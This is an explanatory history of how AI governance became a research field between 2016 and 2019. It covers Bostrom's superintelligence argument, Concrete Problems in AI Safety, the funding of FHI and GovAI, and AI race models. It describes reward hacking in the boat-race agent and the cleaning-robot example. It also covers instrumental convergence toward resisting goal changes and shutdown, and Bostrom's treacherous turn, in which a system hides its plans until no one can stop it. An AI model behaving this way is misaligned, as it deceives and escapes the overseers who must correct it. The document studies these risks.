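# The founding of AI governance as a research field, 2016–2019

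## AI risk research before governance programmes existed

AI governance is the study of the norms, policies and institutions under which people build and use artificial intelligence. It became a research field between 2016 and 2019, when a small group of researchers distinguished it from AI safety, the technical work on building AI systems that do not cause unintended harm. Most of these researchers were at or near the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford. The political scientist Allan Dafoe wrote in *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda for the new field, that safety research focuses on how to build AI, while governance research focuses on the institutions and contexts in which people build and use it.

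Much of what these researchers had read about the dangers of advanced AI was about one technical problem, alignment. Their own questions are hard to follow without understanding it.

### The alignment problem

Alignment is the part of AI safety that deals with making a system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. This is difficult because designers can't give a system their intentions directly. Instead, they specify something measurable, such as a score, and the system gets better at raising the score.

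In 2016 researchers at OpenAI, then a young AI laboratory, used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and shifts towards those that earn reward. A human player understands that the aim is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes what went wrong. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to the moment they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players.

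The agent did very well at the goal its designers had written down but, without any malfunction, failed at the one they intended. They had included the game in a benchmark assuming the two goals were the same. In a video game this kind of failure is funny, and the designers can see it and fix it. The most influential book on AI risk before 2016 was about a system whose designers might be unable to see the failure or fix it.

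### The argument of *Superintelligence*

*Superintelligence* (2014), by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), took up an idea that the mathematician I. J. Good had published in 1965. Good argued that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought such a machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Most of Bostrom's argument concerns that condition.

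*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) set out the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A system could have a great deal of it and care only about counting the grains of sand on a particular island. Bostrom answered the objection that a sufficiently intelligent being would work out what is right and act on it. He argued that even if moral facts exist and move every fully rational agent, a machine could be superb at means-ends reasoning while lacking whatever faculty grasps those facts. The thesis concerns what is possible, not which goals designers are likely to produce, though Bostrom did think a simple goal like sand-counting would be easier to build in than human values.

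Bostrom also argued for instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals are likely to share some intermediate aims because those aims help with almost any goal. A machine built to count grains of sand has a reason to stay in existence and to resist having its goal rewritten, because it would stop counting if it were destroyed or given another goal. Better reasoning, better technology and more resources are also useful for nearly any goal. Bostrom allowed for exceptions (an agent might alter its own goals so that partners could trust its promises, for instance), but the general tendency is what makes orthogonality alarming, since even a goal with no malice in it can give a machine a reason to avoid correction and to take resources that people need.

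So far the argument applies to any capable system, however slowly it arrives. The third step is about speed. Bostrom treated the growth of a system's intelligence as effort divided by difficulty, or

dI/dt = O/R

where I is the system's intelligence, O is "optimization power", the effort going into improving it, and R is "recalcitrance", its resistance to improvement. At first the developers and the wider world supply nearly all of O. Past a crossover point the system itself supplies most of it. If O then rises in proportion to I while R stays constant, growth is exponential. If R climbs as fast as O does, growth is merely steady. Bostrom did not rule out a slow takeoff, but he thought a fast or moderate one a serious possibility.

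Critics challenged every part of the formula. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a journal review of the book, collected their objections. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is a name for having many good mental modules and cannot be improved in any single place, so one project was unlikely to outpace everyone else combined. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology strongly affects how fast it improves, which casts doubt on the link between O and progress. Yoshua Bengio, a leading machine-learning researcher, suspected that growing complexity would obstruct progress, in effect raising R. Brundage concluded that the book had shown an intelligence explosion to be worth serious research but had not settled whether one would happen.

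The speed of an AI takeoff matters because it affects whether one project could gain what Bostrom called a "decisive strategic advantage". Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), written for an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarised this as a lead in technology and other assets "sufficient for complete world domination". In the historical cases Bostrom looked at, the leading project was typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next. A six-month lead would mean little in a takeoff lasting decades, but in one lasting three weeks, the leader would finish before the runner-up began. The winner could then form what Bostrom called a singleton, a single global decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major coordination problems.

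Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in the same discussion. He pointed out that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with a better tool still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. When another participant answered that overpowering the world's armies might be enough, Christiano replied that even a 1,000-fold jump would leave the team smaller than those armies. He agreed that a very fast and unexpected leap could produce a decisive advantage, but he thought such a leap unlikely.

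The last step in the argument combines the machine's goals with the leading project's advantage. Suppose the project has told its system to make the project's sponsor happy. In a passage from *Superintelligence*, reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, Bostrom described how this system might develop. While it is weak, it can please the sponsor only by being helpful, charming and profitable, so every test is reassuring. Once it is capable enough, it can meet the goal more fully by implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. If it does not yet have a decisive strategic advantage, it has reason to hide this plan until it does and nobody can stop it. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn, and it undercuts the remedy that worked for the boat race, watching the system misbehave and then correcting it. *Artificial intelligence* (2016), a Financial Times profile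 of Bostrom, described the stakes as humankind having only one chance to get the transition right.

The argument's conclusion is more cautious than its reputation suggests. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a premise-by-premise reconstruction of the argument, states the central thesis as a claim about a "plausible default outcome" if an intelligence explosion happens at all. Anyone who accepts all five steps expects one project to build superintelligence first, and expects the outcome for everybody to depend on whether its builders can control it. On this view, laws, markets and treaties matter mainly through their effect on that project. They matter a great deal more to anyone who sides with Hanson or Christiano on the third and fourth steps and so expects many actors to hold powerful AI at once.

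### Where the book dealt with politics

Bostrom addressed this second possibility in his eleventh chapter, on multipolar scenarios, which LessWrong's *Multipolar Scenarios* defines as those in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. He discussed wages and unemployment once machines can do human work, who would own the capital, and whether a divided world might later unify by treaty. In the fourteenth chapter, on strategy, he set out his principle of differential technological development, which is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up those that reduce the danger. He also discussed collaboration there. *Superintelligence 28*, a later instalment of the reading group, summarises the central worry of the collaboration discussion: if several projects are close and the first to succeed gains a great deal, all of them may sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning.

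He focused much more on controlling a superintelligence and choosing its values than on collaboration. Four chapters on those two subjects take up more than ninety of the paperback's roughly 320 pages, while about eleven pages cover collaboration.

Brundage noticed the imbalance at the time. He found Bostrom's strategy chapters clear but abstract, with little to act on. In his view, Bostrom had not explained which technologies to hold back or how to do it, or how to get rival companies to invest in one another in a competitive market. Brundage added that AI already affected billions of people, so governing it more democratically might be worth doing whether or not superintelligence ever came. He later contributed to the governance literature himself. His review also mentioned that Elon Musk had just given $10 million for AI safety research, including $1.5 million for a centre under Bostrom.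 This money later mattered outside safety research as well.

### Accidents become a machine-learning topic

Many machine-learning researchers had little use for arguments about superintelligence. In June 2016, six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, including Christiano, gave them a way to discuss AI risk without those arguments. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) focused on accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real-world AI systems. The six thought that a productive discussion did not need extreme scenarios, which tended to make it speculative and imprecise.

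They sorted accidents by where in the design process things go wrong, and illustrated each kind with an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

| What goes wrong | Research problem | The cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| The designer writes down the wrong objective | Negative side effects | Knocks over a vase because that way is quicker |
| The designer writes down the wrong objective | Reward hacking | Switches off its own vision so that it sees no mess |
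| The right objective is too costly to check often | Scalable oversight | Cannot ask about every item, and must still treat a stray phone differently from a sweet wrapper |
| The system learns by risky trial and error | Safe exploration | Tries a wet mop on an electrical socket |
| Conditions differ from those in training | Distributional shift | Uses office habits on a factory floor |

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) turned the worry about side effects into a research problem. Its example is a robot that might break a vase while carrying a box across a room. A designer can penalise the robot for breaking the vase, but a room holds countless other things to break. A more general fix is to penalise any change, measured as the distance d(s_i, s_0) between the room's present state and its initial state. But the robot would then resist every change, including those made by people. A better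 baseline is the state the room would have reached had the robot done nothing. This also fails in some cases, because doing nothing can be dangerous when the robot is halfway through carrying a heavy box. The paper discussed further candidates and then proposed an experiment. An agent with a simple task would be put in a toy world full of vases, which would be rearranged every round, to see whether it learned to avoid them without being told to.

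Research on AI accidents predates *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which reviewed a large existing literature on robustness and safe exploration. Reward hacking and side effects had received less study, much of it theoretical, and the paper tried to make experiments on them possible. It described the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that had long studied the risks of very advanced AI, as more philosophical than its own. Its list of five problems remained in use. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls the paper a landmark. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) still starts from its categories, although comparing three of them with real cases revealed aspects that existing frameworks handle poorly. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points to a later survey that broadened "safety" to include monitoring and the effects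 of AI on wider systems.

In 2016 Amodei and colleagues drew a tighter boundary. They listed privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy as neighbouring subjects and called research on them urgent, but left it to others. Their example of abuse was a criminal who trains a "smart hacker" system to break into websites. Such a system does what its designer wants, so the damage it does, however great, is not an accident by their definition.

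### Externalities and collective action

The economic concept of an externality helps describe what lay beyond that boundary. An externality is an effect of an activity on people who had no part in the decision. Factory smoke is the textbook case, because the neighbours breathe it while the owner keeps the profit. Amodei and colleagues described avoiding side effects as a stand-in for avoiding negative externalities, though they were thinking of what a machine does to the people around it. The same reasoning applies to the company that sells the machine. If the company collects the revenue from an early release and strangers bear most of the harm when it goes wrong, the company has reason to test less than society as a whole would want, even if its engineers know how to make the product safe.

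A collective action problem arises when each member of a group does what is best for itself, given what the others are doing, and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Bostrom's race between AI projects can take this form. Suppose two laboratories would both prefer that each spend an extra six months on safety tests. Either one can win by skipping the tests if its rival runs them, and will lose by running them if its rival doesn't. So both skip the tests, neither gains on the other, and both face a greater risk of disaster. Researchers at FHI built a formal model of such a race as early as 2013.

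Solving the alignment problem would not by itself ensure that laboratories used the solution or that the owners of AI systems used them well. If the safe method took more time or reduced performance, a laboratory that adopted it would be at a disadvantage to competitors that did not. Even a perfect method without these drawbacks would only make machines do what their owners intend, and some owners might intend harm. Dafoe later named four sources of catastrophe from advanced AI, all of which he described as negative externalities: misaligned superhuman systems, entrenched totalitarian rule, war between great powers, and competition so severe that it erodes whatever people value. The last three could come about even if machines worked exactly as intended. The researchers who founded AI governance therefore began by assuming, for the sake of argument, that the technical problem could be solved,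 and asked what else must go right.

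## How the first governance programmes were formed, 2015–2018

### The 2015 safety grants

AI governance got its first funding from a competition for AI safety research. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston non-profit founded the year before, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million soon afterwards, and FLI set aside about $6 million for a first round of grants. Researchers could apply for project funding or propose a new centre for policy and forecasting. Nearly 300 applied, and FLI announced in *$11M AI safety research program launched* that 37 teams would share about $7 million.

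The extra money came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had grown out of the charity evaluator GiveWell. According to *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), its staff read the applications, decided that strong ones would miss out, and added $1,186,000. They wanted to pay for more research and to keep capable academics from giving up on the subject after a rejection. They also thought that the research might turn out to be useless, and that more attention to AI risk might lead governments to pass counterproductive regulation, although on balance they expected grants like this one to make such regulation less likely.

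Most of the winning projects were technical. One team, for example, planned to infer people's preferences from their behaviour, even when that behaviour is irrational. A few projects concerned law or policy. Peter Asaro would study who is liable when an autonomous system causes harm, and Seth Baum would model the steps people might take to build superintelligence and estimate how much government action could help. But the largest grant, $1.5 million, or just over a fifth of the total, went to Nick Bostrom for a joint research centre at Oxford and Cambridge.

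Kumar (2016) reproduced Bostrom's case for the centre in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom*. Policy for earlier technologies such as nuclear fission had often come after they were in use. Bostrom argued that this would be too late for superintelligence, because safety strategies might take decades to put in place. His proposed centre would therefore develop and test policies for governments and companies before the technology existed.

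The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), dated 1 July, put the grant at £1 million. Announcements that summer used more than one name for the centre. The Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015) called it the "Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence". It later became the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre (SAIRC). FLI gave its founding date as 2015, but Sandberg, one of the Future of Humanity Institute's longest-serving researchers, said in his history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that it started in 2016.

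SAIRC's early work was only partly about policy. Kumar listed a paper by Bostrom on openness in AI development, a draft by the philosopher Toby Ord on lessons from the atomic bomb, and *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a technical paper about stopping a learning system without teaching it to avoid being stopped. One of the centre's two workshops covered international governance and surveillance, and the other covered geopolitics and many technical control problems. In 2016 the same people were still doing both policy and technical research in the same building, on one grant.

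### The Cambridge centres

SAIRC's Cambridge partner was the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which opened in 2012 to study threats to humanity's survival. Its executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had been an administrator at FHI, and he led SAIRC with Bostrom.

CSER also helped to win a much larger grant. In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, gave the University of Cambridge £10 million for a Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. CSER and a Cambridge humanities centre had developed the proposal, but the new centre would stand alone, according to CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015). The philosopher Huw Price was to direct it. Its partners were Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts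 of machine intelligence* (2015). FHI received part of the money.

The Leverhulme Centre had about ten times SAIRC's funding and a broader subject. Price's colleagues would examine technical, practical and philosophical questions about AI in the short and long term. SAIRC's proposal dealt explicitly with long-term effects and with systems that exceed human abilities in most domains. The programme that took the name "governance" grew out of SAIRC and kept its emphasis on advanced AI.

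### Why Open Philanthropy made AI a priority

In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, explained in his essay *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* why the organisation would put much more staff time and money into the subject. He applied the tests it used for any cause: how much is at stake, how few others are working on it, and how much a funder could achieve.

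Karnofsky defined transformative AI as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, and he thought it had at least a 10 percent chance of arriving within twenty years. He thought it could bring enormous benefits but could also cause a global catastrophe, either through misuse or because systems pursued badly specified goals. Widespread use of AI might also do harm without any misuse or accident, he added, for instance by automating jobs that many people depend on. He considered these dangers neglected because few people worked on them, while companies were spending heavily to make AI more capable. He saw room for a funder to support both technical safety research and work on policy and strategy.

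The 10 percent figure rested largely on the judgement of Karnofsky and his advisers. The argument would still hold if the figure were considerably lower, since even a small chance of a global catastrophe can justify some spending when hardly anyone else is funding work on it. It is harder to show that money spent in 2016 would help. Neither the systems nor the institutions that might govern them existed yet, and a grant-maker could wait years to learn whether its grants had been useful.

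Karnofsky's reasoning was common among effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Dafoe used a version of it in a talk to effective altruists in Boston in 2017. He argued that a research group that wants to reduce deaths from war should give priority to understanding rare, enormous wars, even though civil wars are the most common kind. The two world wars killed far more people than the many small wars around them, and a future war could be larger still.

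Dafoe then extended the argument to extinction. If Earth could support a billion people at a time for another billion years, about 10,000 trillion people would live, so even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction would have great expected value. He warned the audience not to take the numbers too seriously, since he meant them as a way of thinking about priorities. This reasoning led him from studying war to studying AI.

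### Dafoe's move from Yale to Oxford

Dafoe was an assistant professor of political science at Yale who had studied why some states stay at peace and how reputation and honour lead others to war. Accounts disagree on when he left Yale. The Oxford Martin School's later biography, *Allan Dafoe*, places his professorship there before 2016, while Sandberg wrote that he joined FHI in 2017.

Documents from the time mostly support Sandberg. In its update for the third quarter of 2016, the Future of Humanity Institute (2016) described Dafoe as one of its research associates and a political scientist at Yale. A year later, the institute (2017) reported that he had taken a year's sabbatical from Yale to work with its researchers. In January 2018, a notice for a talk at Stanford, CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution* (2018), still listed him as an assistant professor at Yale.

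In 2016 he set up his first organisation at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Global Politics of AI Research Group, with Carrick Flynn. Bostrom recalled that Flynn, a Yale law graduate, had first come to FHI as a volunteer and done the lowest-level office work. By the time of FHI's *Annual Review 2016*, the group had eleven research members and more than thirty volunteers. It planned to study the politics of AI development within and between countries, track investment, and look for ways to keep the great powers at peace. FHI also hired Miles Brundage that year as a policy research fellow for SAIRC.

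In 2017, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) still called AI governance "AI strategy". Its *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* defined AI strategy as understanding how geopolitics, governance structures and strategic trends will affect the development of advanced AI. The institute listed it as one of four research areas, separate from AI safety.

In his Boston talk, Dafoe connected the two areas with the conjecture that aligning an AI system may be fairly easy if its builders have enough time to test the finished system, and almost impossible if they don't. If so, safety depends on whether competition leaves developers the time and incentive to test. A questioner objected that people had spent thousands of years trying to work out what a good life is, so a couple of years of testing seemed optimistic. Dafoe replied that the conjecture concerned only whether one person who already knew what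 they wanted could build a machine to pursue it. How to combine many people's wishes, and what people ought to want, were further problems. He called the conjecture plausible but offered no evidence for it. More time for testing helps only if tests can reveal the problem, and a system that behaves well until nobody can stop it, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, could pass even a long test.

The strategy team grew while Dafoe was on sabbatical. Jade Leung joined as a doctoral student in international relations, Ben Garfinkel worked on historical cases of international governance, and Baobao Zhang, a Yale doctoral student visiting Oxford, ran surveys of public opinion. In its update for the last quarter of 2017, the Future of Humanity Institute (2018) announced that it had formed the Governance of AI Program, with Bostrom and Dafoe as co-directors. The program would mainly study future advanced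 systems but also follow current uses of AI in politics, justice, the economy and cybersecurity. It aimed to steer the development of AI "toward the common good".

The group became a centre in 2018, though no single day marks the change. In May, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) introduced Dafoe as director of the Center for the Governance of AI. On 27 August, Dafoe put that name, with British spelling, on the title page of the group's research agenda. Three days later, the Future of Life Institute's *Governing AI* (2018) still called it the Governance of AI Program and described it as the main research programme to have evolved from SAIRC. Dafoe wrote in *GovAI Annual Report 2018* that the new title was meant to signal the group's growth and its plans to grow further. The short name GovAI refers to both the programme and the centre.

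### Staff and money at the end of 2018

At the end of 2018, GovAI was still small, with five full-time researchers and affiliates at places such as Yale and ETH Zurich. It had also recently hired Jade Leung and Markus Anderljung, who together filled one and a half project-manager posts. Dafoe had earlier told Wiblin that "almost a dozen of us" were working on governance, a number that probably included affiliates and part-time colleagues. The group counted more than ten research outputs for the year, including reports on China's AI strategy and on malicious uses of AI.

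The finances of Dafoe's group are easy to misread because he listed a £13.3 million grant to the whole of FHI in the same sentence of the annual report as two much smaller grants connected with the group. Sandberg recorded another large grant to the institute, from 2017. Open Philanthropy had also supported Dafoe's research directly through two gifts to Yale, which paid for two research assistants, travel and part of the cost of his work in Oxford. After he moved, Open Philanthropy made another gift, to Oxford, for the same research.

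| Recipient | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| FHI as a whole | Open Philanthropy, 2017 | £1.6 million |
| FHI as a whole | Open Philanthropy, 2018 | £13.3 million |
| Yale, for Dafoe's research | Open Philanthropy, 2017 | $299,320 |
| Oxford, for Dafoe's research | Open Philanthropy, after the Yale gifts | £323,646 (about $430,000) |
| GovAI | Future of Life Institute | $276,000 |
| GovAI and Baobao Zhang, jointly | Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund | $250,000 |

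The four grants for Dafoe's research and his group total about $1.26 million, less than a tenth of what Open Philanthropy gave FHI in those two years. GovAI also benefited from the larger grants, since FHI housed it and helped with its hiring, but Dafoe gave no figure for its share. Sandberg wrote that much of the £13.3 million was never spent, because Oxford's philosophy faculty had little capacity to process appointments and later froze hiring.

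The field depended on a small circle of people who knew one another. Open Philanthropy disclosed in 2015 that Nick Beckstead, who took part in its decision on the FLI grants, had worked at FHI and was still a research associate there. He was also the investigator for Open Philanthropy's later gift to Oxford for Dafoe's research. With so few specialists in the subject, a funder could hardly find informed advisers without ties to the applicants. But support from a funder this close to FHI is weak evidence that outsiders shared FHI's priorities. The Leverhulme grant is better evidence of outside interest, although it funded work on a broader subject.

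### The shortage of answerable questions

Even with funding, many capable people who wanted to work on AI governance could not yet find a useful role. In a September 2017 essay, *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, Flynn argued that the main obstacle was that the research questions were tangled together and badly defined. Existing institutions also had little capacity to take on and supervise newcomers.

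Flynn coined the term "disentanglement research" for taking a subject in which nobody has settled the basic concepts, questions or methods and separating it into problems that other people can work on. He named Bostrom as someone unusually good at it. He thought few people could do such research, particularly with little supervision, but that each success would let many others work on a large area. Much concrete policy work would have to wait for this research, because nobody knew which policies to recommend. Flynn advised most readers to build expertise and move into influential positions so that they would be ready when clearer directions emerged.

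The question of how the world should govern advanced AI is too vague to research directly. In the proposal for its grant from the Future of Life Institute, which the institute published as *Governance of AI Programme* (2023), Dafoe's group, GovAI, divided part of the question into four lines of work. The group would study the state of AI research and policy thinking in China, and relations between governments and AI companies. It would also ask whether states could verify agreements on the development and use of AI, and which properties of AI systems might affect how states approach governing them. Verification is still a difficult question, but a researcher can begin by asking what an inspector would need to see.

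Other members of the group described the same difficulty. When Dafoe presented his work at Yale, someone asked how he would be empirical about it, and he conceded that data about the future are hard to get. He told Wiblin and Harris that researchers were still working out which problems were most important and tractable. In a passage from 2018, three years after SAIRC won its grant to develop and test policies, Kumar quoted Leung as saying that the group did not yet have sufficiently robust and concrete policy recommendations for the near term.

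Flynn and Dafoe did not agree on who could help, however. In the same year as Flynn's essay, Dafoe told his Boston audience that the field needed "virtually every skill set", from mathematical modelling to media strategy. Flynn drew mainly on his experience of building FHI's team, which was good evidence about how many people FHI could absorb but weaker evidence about the field as a whole. He did allow that some specialist knowledge was useful immediately, and GovAI's first studies support this. A survey of experts or a report on Chinese policy could go ahead while the larger conceptual questions remained open.

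Brundage had published a broader guide to the same careers a few months before Flynn, through 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on how to do good with their working lives. He separated issues that governments already faced, such as liability for driverless cars, from those that would arise mainly with much more advanced AI. He wrote for people who wanted to make policy as well as those who wanted to study it, and pointed them beyond universities to governments and AI laboratories.

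### Policy work inside the laboratories

Private companies mattered to GovAI because, as Leung argued in 2018, they were the only prominent actors openly trying to build AI with general, human-level abilities. According to Dafoe, the heads of OpenAI and DeepMind were already asking what voting rule should govern a superintelligence. He saw the Partnership on AI, an industry body that had recently admitted non-profits, including FHI, as the main site of AI governance for the time being.

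DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google, opened a research unit, DeepMind Ethics & Society, in October 2017. The unit studied subjects including privacy, fairness, the economic effects of AI and the management of AI risks, and Bostrom was one of its outside fellows. At OpenAI, Jack Clark, a former technology journalist who had joined in 2016, led the policy work. Brundage moved there from FHI in 2018. Researchers in such teams could see new systems before outsiders and try to change how their employer behaved. But they worked for one of the competing companies they studied, and their employer could decide what they published.

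OpenAI published a charter in April 2018 that set out its position on competition. It said it was concerned that the late stages of developing highly autonomous, generally capable AI could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building such AI first.

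## Early theory of AI races and openness, 2013–2018

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had already modelled mathematically the kind of race that OpenAI's charter warned of. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), they asked how much safety developers would give up to finish first, and what would make them give up less. FHI released the paper as a technical report, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016. Dafoe cited it in his 2018 agenda, which has a section on race dynamics and another on avoiding or ending a race.

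### A model of racing teams

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, its skill at building AI, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions don't affect the probability of disaster because the losers never finish building their AIs.

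Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the team's "enmity" towards the other teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins as long as the AI is safe, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe AI is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues left out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

Each team's capability is random, with every value between 0 and a maximum µ equally likely. A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions, so the larger µ is, the less likely this is to change the winner. If µ is 10, one point rarely changes the winner, but if µ is 0.1, it nearly always can. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which extends the model, describes µ as the average difficulty of developing the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe.

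Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own.

### How much safety a leader can afford

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the best team leads the second by Δ. The leader wants the highest s that still wins. The runner-up can overtake it only by making up the gap, which means choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. It would then win and succeed with a probability of about s − Δ. If the runner-up holds back, the leader wins, and the runner-up can expect s(1 − e), the chance that the leader's AI is safe multiplied by the value of a rival's success. Overtaking doesn't pay as long as

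s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e)

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1, since nobody can be more than totally safe. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result.

With a lead of 0.2, the outcome depends heavily on enmity.

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

At an enmity of 0.5, a leader with a safety level of 0.4 leaves the runner-up with nothing to gain by overtaking. Holding back is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the runner-up, and overtaking is worth the same because it would require cutting safety to 0.2. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, holding back would be worth 0.3 and overtaking 0.4, so the leader would lose. At an enmity of 1, the runner-up gets nothing from a rival's success and would drop every precaution to win. The leader therefore has to cut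 its own safety until the runner-up would lose even without precautions.

The runner-up never wins in this equilibrium. Any disaster comes from the leader, which would have chosen total safety if no rival were close behind. The paper gives all teams the same enmity, but the derivation uses only the runner-up's. Even a leader with no ill will towards the other teams therefore has to reduce its safety precautions if the runner-up fears its victory.

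### More teams and more information

The paper compares this case with two others. In one, each team knows only its own capability. In the other, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought the second case was close to the state of AI research at the time, since organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

If a team that knows nothing about any team's capability cuts safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en), again capped at 1. When a team knows only its own capability, the same reasoning gives s = c/(en − e + 1), so weaker teams take fewer precautions.

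The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 19% | 33% | 44% | 67% |
| All capabilities | 23% | 42% | 45% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the risk throughout this table. When capabilities are public, a larger field tends to put the top two teams closer together. When teams don't know any capabilities, including their own, each team in a larger field is less likely to win and so has less to lose from recklessness. Adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams cut corners on safety, and the winner of a large field is unlikely to be weak. At µ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams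 to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1 percent. With public capabilities, the same change raises it from about 10 percent to 22 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that information adds to the danger. A team that knows it is weak has reason to take risks, and a leader that can see a close rival has reason to cut its precautions. A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rivals' can't tell when cutting precautions would decide the race. Complete ignorance is always safest in their model, but public information can be safer than private information when µ and enmity are both low. Danger therefore doesn't always rise as teams learn more, contrary to the paper's abstract.

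These results depend on the assumptions that the team with the highest score always wins, however small the margin, and that teams choose once and cannot wait to learn more. The model counts only precautions that don't help a team win as safety, whereas a real company may sell more if its customers will pay for a safer product. Every team also draws its capability from the same range, so the model cannot show how much skill two teams would gain by merging. The paper's recommendations nevertheless included merging teams, as well as building trust between groups and favouring lines of research in which risk-taking brings little advantage. The paper offers no way to measure e or µ for a real laboratory, so its percentages are best read as showing the direction of each factor's effect.

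### Bostrom on openness

If a lead over rivals makes a developer safer, it matters whether developers give up their lead by sharing their work. OpenAI had made openness part of its identity, and Musk, one of its founders, had argued that the best defence against misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) examined how publishing code and research would affect two problems in the long run. These were alignment, which he called the control problem, and the political problem, his term for getting those whom AI empowers to use it for the common good.

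Bostrom found openness mostly beneficial in the short term, since it spreads useful techniques cheaply. He saw a problem near the end of a race to superintelligence. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data, and more of them are close to the front. If a safety mechanism takes six months to design and test once the rest of the system works, a developer with a year's lead can do the work, but one with a week's lead would lose first place to someone less careful. Similarly, if a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer far in front can accept the handicap, and only for a while. Bostrom expected that, with enough competitors, at least one would go ahead without adequate safeguards.

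Bostrom also saw benefits in openness. Sharing makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of AI. Outside researchers can find safety problems that insiders miss, and Bostrom suspected that developers fool themselves more easily about safety than about capability, because they get more feedback on capability. A developer who expects to share in the benefits even after losing the race also has less reason to rush. In the race model, openness can reduce both the lead (Δ) and the enmity (e). The leader's safety depends on the ratio Δ/e, so the effect on risk depends on which falls by the larger proportion. Bostrom judged that closer competition was, on balance, bad for humanity's long-term survival, but he called his analysis tentative and had no data on how far publication narrows a lead.

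Bostrom also doubted the argument that openness would produce many AI systems of similar strength that keep one another in check. He argued that systems built from the same public code might share the same flaw, and that nothing guaranteed they would balance each other in a way that protects people. He pointed out that competition among many humans had done little to protect the other hominid species.

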